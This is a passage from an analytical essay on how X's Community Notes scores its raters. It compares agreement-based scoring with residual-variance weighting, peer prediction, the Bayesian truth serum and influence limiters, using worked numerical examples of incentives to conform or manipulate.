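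There is no direct evidence that raters do this, and some react in the opposite way. About 5% of the suggestions on collaborative notes objected to the use of AI. X could measure both reactions by hiding the AI label from a random group of raters and comparing their votes with everyone else's.

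## Scoring raters without rewarding agreement

Any large rating system attracts some people who click without reading and others who vote to bury notes they dislike. The platform needs to give these people less influence without doing the same to careful raters who honestly disagree. It usually doesn't have the right answer for every note, so it can't just count each rater's mistakes and has to judge raters mainly from the ratings themselves.

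Rewarding all raters equally is a poor alternative to rewarding agreement. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) points out that people on a flat payment may rush through many questions, and that scoring them against the majority discourages honesty and misses good information from the minority.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose votes the rating model predicts well, whichever side they are on. Their method has four steps:

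1. Fit the rating model as usual, with all raters counting equally.
2. Subtract the model's prediction from each rating. The remainder is called the residual.
3. Average each rater's squared residuals to get their residual variance.
4. Fit the model again, giving each rater a weight of 1 ÷ residual variance.

Suppose one contributor is far to the minority side and votes against most verdicts, but nearly always votes as the model predicts for someone in that position. Their residual variance is 0.02, which gives them a weight of 50. A second contributor is on the majority side and matches most verdicts, but votes erratically, with a residual variance of 0.10 and a weight of 10. X's agreement filter would probably exclude the first contributor and keep the second.

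Suppose that, after allowing for leniency and position on the axis, the dissenter's vote on a new note implies an intercept of 0.2 and the erratic rater's vote implies 0.6. A plain average gives 0.40, just enough for Helpful status. The weighted average is (50 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 60, or about 0.27. Statisticians combine noisy measurements this way because it gives the most precise average, and here it reduces the variance of the error from 0.030 to 0.017.

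Alimohammadi and colleagues tested the method on about a year of ratings up to June 2024, using each week's fit to predict the next week's ratings. Compared with the ordinary fit, the mean absolute error was 5.73% lower and the median was 27.99% lower. They argue that better predictions would let X reach verdicts with fewer ratings and so show notes sooner, but they did not measure this.

The large difference between the two figures suggests that the method mostly improved predictions that were already fairly good. Five made-up errors show how this can happen:

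| | Errors | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.330 | 0.200 |
| Weighted fit | 0.06, 0.10, 0.144, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.311 | 0.144 |

The mean error falls by about 6% and the median error by 28%, but the two largest errors grow. A method that concentrates on predictable raters could easily produce this pattern.

Differences between raters' weights may not explain the whole improvement. Ratings lie between 0 and 1, so a rater's residual variance is at most about 0.25 and every weight is at least about 4. The published formula leaves the penalties on large values unchanged, so they become at least about four times weaker relative to the ratings. Giving every rater the same large weight would show how much of the gain comes from weaker penalties alone.

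The test also left out X's agreement filter. Both fits used the same raters, including people X would have excluded because their ratings disagreed with too many verdicts. The results therefore show that weighting by residuals predicts ratings better than no weighting, but the test did not compare this weighting with the agreement-based scoring it is meant to replace.

### Who would gain from the new weights

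Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no other fixed positive weights estimate note intercepts more precisely than theirs. Their proof assumes honest ratings. They expect the method to reduce the incentive to conform, but call its effect on incentives "a separate behavioral question".

Their own model of conformity gives some reason for doubt, because it implies that conforming makes raters more predictable. In the earlier example, conforming cut a rater's random error from 0.09 to about 0.044, which would raise their weight from 11 to 23. Raters no longer have to match the verdict, but they would still gain weight by voting like everyone else.

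Partisans could gain even more weight. Suppose a rater approves every note from their own side and rejects every note from the other. The model soon predicts nearly all of these votes, so the rater's residual variance might be 0.01 and their weight 100. Another rater leans the same way but checks the sources and votes against their side a fifth of the time. If the model cannot predict when, their residual variance is about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and their weight is about 6, so the partisan counts 16 times as much.

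Some careless raters would also receive high weights. If someone rates every note Helpful, the model attributes this to leniency, and the residuals contain only the differences in quality that the rater ignored. If note intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.2, the residual variance would be about 0.04 and the rater's weight 25, which is higher than the erratic rater's weight in the earlier example.

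The method also protects dissent only when the model can explain it. A doctor who usually votes with the left but rejects medically inaccurate notes that everyone else likes will look erratic. So will people who disagree about trust in institutions, which Andreou and Sirivianos found to be a separate axis. Predicting votes more accurately helps estimate what raters think, but it is not evidence that they are right.

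### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; final version 2005) proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The method turns each person's rating into a forecast of another person's rating, then scores the forecast. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied the idea to evaluating and training language models when reliable supervision is unavailable.

In the original example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%, so 65% of buyers are satisfied overall. A dissatisfied buyer has learned that the product is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it. If the system rewarded agreement, this buyer would do better by claiming to be satisfied.

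Peer prediction instead uses the buyer's report to estimate how likely the next buyer is to give each possible answer. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the next buyer actually gives. Scores closer to zero are better.

| The dissatisfied buyer reports | Implied chance that the next buyer is satisfied | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 54% | −0.69 |
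| Satisfied | 71% | −0.75 |

Honest reports score higher on average because a false report implies too optimistic a forecast. But this requires the system to know all these probabilities and raters to believe the same ones. Suppose X used the same numbers, and a minority-aligned rater knew from experience that 75% of other raters like the kind of note that this rater dislikes. An honest Not Helpful would then score −0.66 on average, and an insincere Helpful −0.57. The rater gains by misreporting whenever they expect more than about 63% of others to vote Helpful.

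X could use separate probabilities for each side of the axis. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser discuss estimating the probabilities from past ratings and allowing for differences in taste and belief. But if raters have been conforming, probabilities estimated from their past ratings will be wrong.

Another weakness is that raters can do well by all giving the same answer. If every buyer always reports satisfaction, each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) lists this among the method's basic limits, noting that honesty is only one of several stable outcomes. Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple version of the game repeatedly. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the workers were less truthful under peer prediction than when they had no incentive to tell the truth. Telling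 the truth took no effort in that game, so the experiment did not test whether rewards make people more careful.

### The Bayesian truth serum

With Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), the scorer does not need to know the probabilities in advance. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes the method as rewarding "surprisingly common" answers, those that more people give than the group predicted.

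Suppose 30% of raters call a note Not Helpful, but raters predicted 20% on average. The score for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Not Helpful scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = +0.41, while Helpful scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.13. Prelec used a geometric average of the predictions, but a simple average is enough here. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions.

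The method can therefore reward a minority opinion. It relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who finds a note misleading will expect more people to find it misleading than someone who likes the note would. If everyone started with the same beliefs, each person should expect their honest answer to be the one whose popularity others underestimate.

The main tests of the truth serum asked people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. The method gave lower scores to people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and people paid by their score made fewer such claims. This is encouraging, but whether someone has heard of a brand is a matter of fact, whereas a partisan may sincerely find a note helpful because of the side it favours.

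In a polarised crowd, raters may know the size of each camp well. If everyone correctly predicts a 70/30 split, neither answer is surprising and both score zero. But suppose the larger camp habitually underestimates dissent, so that its 70 members predict 10% Not Helpful while the 30 members of the smaller camp predict 20%. The average prediction is 13%, so Not Helpful earns +0.84 and Helpful −0.22. A contributor who noticed the pattern could score higher by pretending to dissent. X would also have to ask an extra question about every note.

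### Comparing votes across many notes

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) presents a scoring method that needs only ordinary ratings. It builds on a method by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, which rewards two people for agreeing on the same item and deducts points if they also agree on unrelated items.

Suppose two raters both call the same note Helpful, and each earns one point. On other notes, the first voted Not Helpful once, and the second voted Helpful once and Not Helpful once. If we pick one of these unrelated votes at random from each rater, the two match half the time, so the deduction is 0.5 and each rater keeps 0.5 points. If both had voted Helpful on everything, the deduction would be 1 and they would keep nothing. Raters therefore gain nothing by agreeing to give the same answer every time.

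When raters have more than two options, rewarding only exact agreement can be a mistake, because if one person chooses Helpful, another may be more likely to choose Somewhat Helpful. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 marks that students on online courses gave each other. The condition that makes it safe to reward exact agreement held for only about a third of questions with three options. Their scoring method also gives credit for different answers that tend to occur together, and it can learn these pairings from the ratings.

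The method tolerates some differences between raters, but every pair must have the same pattern of correlation. With two options, this means that one person's approval must make everyone else's approval more likely, which is often false in a polarised crowd. Suppose half the notes favour each camp, and everyone in camps of 70 and 30 votes for their own side. Two members of the same camp earn 0.5 when the system pairs them, and members of opposite camps lose 0.5. A minority-aligned rater whom the system pairs at random can expect:

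| How the rater votes | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Honestly, with the smaller camp | −0.2 |
| Helpful every time | 0 |
| With the larger camp | +0.2 |

The pressure to conform returns in full. Pairing people only with members of their own camp would remove it, but would also give 0.5 points to anyone who checked only which side a note favoured. Shnayder and colleagues recognise the general problem and knew of no peer-prediction scheme that accounted for it. For example, students could agree on an essay's mark by judging its length.

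X could instead subtract the rating that each rater's political position predicts and reward agreement in what remains. That would work if people on both sides noticed the same strengths and weaknesses in a note. If their ratings of a note had nothing in common beyond what politics predicts, there would be no shared information left to reward. *Theorist Toolbox* describes a grading scheme that failed for this reason. It scored graders against a residual unrelated to their own information, so grading honestly earned them no more than giving the same grade every time.

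### Limiting how much damage a rater can do

Peer prediction also assumes that raters care about their score and not about what happens to the note. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it customers. Many contributors join Community Notes because they want certain corrections shown, and a determined partisan will accept a slightly lower score to keep a correction hidden.

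*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes an influence limiter for systems that recommend items to a particular user. The system records how each new rating changes its prediction for that user. Once the user rates the item, raters who made the prediction more accurate gain influence, and those who made it less accurate lose influence. The method does not depend on people caring about points.

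Suppose the system predicts a rating of 0.5 and a new vote would raise this to 0.7. If the user later rates the item 1, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. If the user rates it 0, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.49, a loss of 0.24. A rater with only 0.05 in credit is not allowed to risk a loss of 0.24, so the limiter lets their vote raise the prediction only to about 0.55.

A rater who copies the current prediction earns nothing because the prediction doesn't change, while a dissenter who is right can earn a lot. The limiter needs someone whose later rating can serve as the correct answer, but it doesn't need raters to share beliefs or even a majority of them to be honest. X produces one verdict for everybody. If it used that verdict as the correct answer, contributors would again gain by predicting it. If it used later ratings by ordinary readers, a vote that improved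 predictions for one camp might worsen them for the other, so X would have to track each rater's influence separately for each camp.

The other drawback is that honest newcomers start with almost no influence. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each genuine rater grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and that no equally secure method can avoid a loss of this order. If the permitted damage is one unit, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand would roughly double the loss. Their guarantee covers only a vote's immediate effect, so it does not protect against an attacker who votes to mislead later predictions.

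### Simpler changes to X's rules

X could mix in test notes that experts have already checked and score raters on those. Shnayder and colleagues cite a similar proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth. Suppose a careful rater gets 85% of test notes right, a careless one gets 50%, and the pass mark is 14 out of 20. About 98% of careful raters would pass, compared with 6% of careless ones. Many contributors could rate the same test notes, so the experts would not need to check many.

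It is hard to choose notes that measure raters' care rather than their trust in the experts. A note about a wrongly dated photograph or an official vote count would be a fair test, but one about a disputed public health judgement might exclude people for their views. X would also need to replace the notes regularly, because saboteurs who recognised them could rate them honestly and other notes dishonestly.

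**Delayed or hidden scores.** If contributors saw only a monthly total, they could not easily work out which ratings had lowered it. This would make it harder to learn how to conform, but contributors would still have a reason to do so as long as permission to write notes depended on their score. Hiding scores completely would be difficult because X publishes its code and ratings, so contributors could calculate their own.

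Notes without a verdict already carry no penalty. X could also exempt notes that reach a verdict even though the two sides rate them very differently, since these put the most pressure on minority-aligned raters. It would have to ignore both matches and misses on these notes, because removing only the penalty for misses would still favour insincere votes. In the earlier example of a contributor who expects to be outvoted, removing that penalty would raise the value of an insincere vote from 0.4 points to 0.5, and that of an honest vote from −0.4 to 0.1. Voting honestly would then be better than not voting, so fewer people might stay silent.

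If ratings of contested notes are exempt from the penalty, hostile raters could escape it by making a note look contested. X could reduce this risk by leaving out a person's own rating when deciding whether that rating is exempt, but a coordinated group could still make a note look contested.

### The case for keeping agreement-based scores

X defends its scores by arguing that they improve quality and make manipulation harder. According to the Community Notes documentation, the scores give more influence to people who are good at identifying notes that different sides find helpful. Under the bridging rule, a Helpful verdict usually requires some support from both sides, so someone whose ratings repeatedly differ from the verdicts is not merely disagreeing with the larger camp.

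The filter is also fairly lenient, since a rater can disagree with a third of the verdicts and still pass. Suppose a minority-aligned rater matches 90% of verdicts on undisputed notes but only 40% on divisive ones. If 70% of their eligible ratings are on undisputed notes, they score 75% and pass. If the share is 50%, they score 65% and X excludes them. The filter is therefore most likely to exclude minority-aligned raters who specialise in divisive subjects.

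Checking how often raters match verdicts can catch careless rating that residual weights would reward. On human notes in June 2026, a rater who voted Helpful every time would have matched about 54% of verdicts and failed the check. The result depends on the mix of verdicts, and the same rater would have passed in Purnell's earlier data.

Agreement scores also slow organised attacks, because an attacker's accounts have to vote with the consensus for a while before they can count in the final calculation. With residual weights, accounts that consistently vote down one side's notes could gain influence as soon as they had enough ratings for the model to place them.

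X has published little evidence of how well any of this works. The documentation gives aims but no measurements, and describes the scores as "a simple first approach". X said the writing requirement improved notes. If it did, the benefit may have come from making newcomers practise rating before writing, which X could require without scoring them on agreement.

Researchers could test part of X's case with the public code and ratings. They could run the algorithm with the agreement filter, with residual weights and with neither, then ask a politically balanced panel of experts to check the notes whose status changes. If the filter mostly blocks inaccurate notes, X would have a good reason to keep it despite some conformity. But people cast these votes while X was scoring them on agreement, so it would take an experiment to find out how they would vote under another rule.
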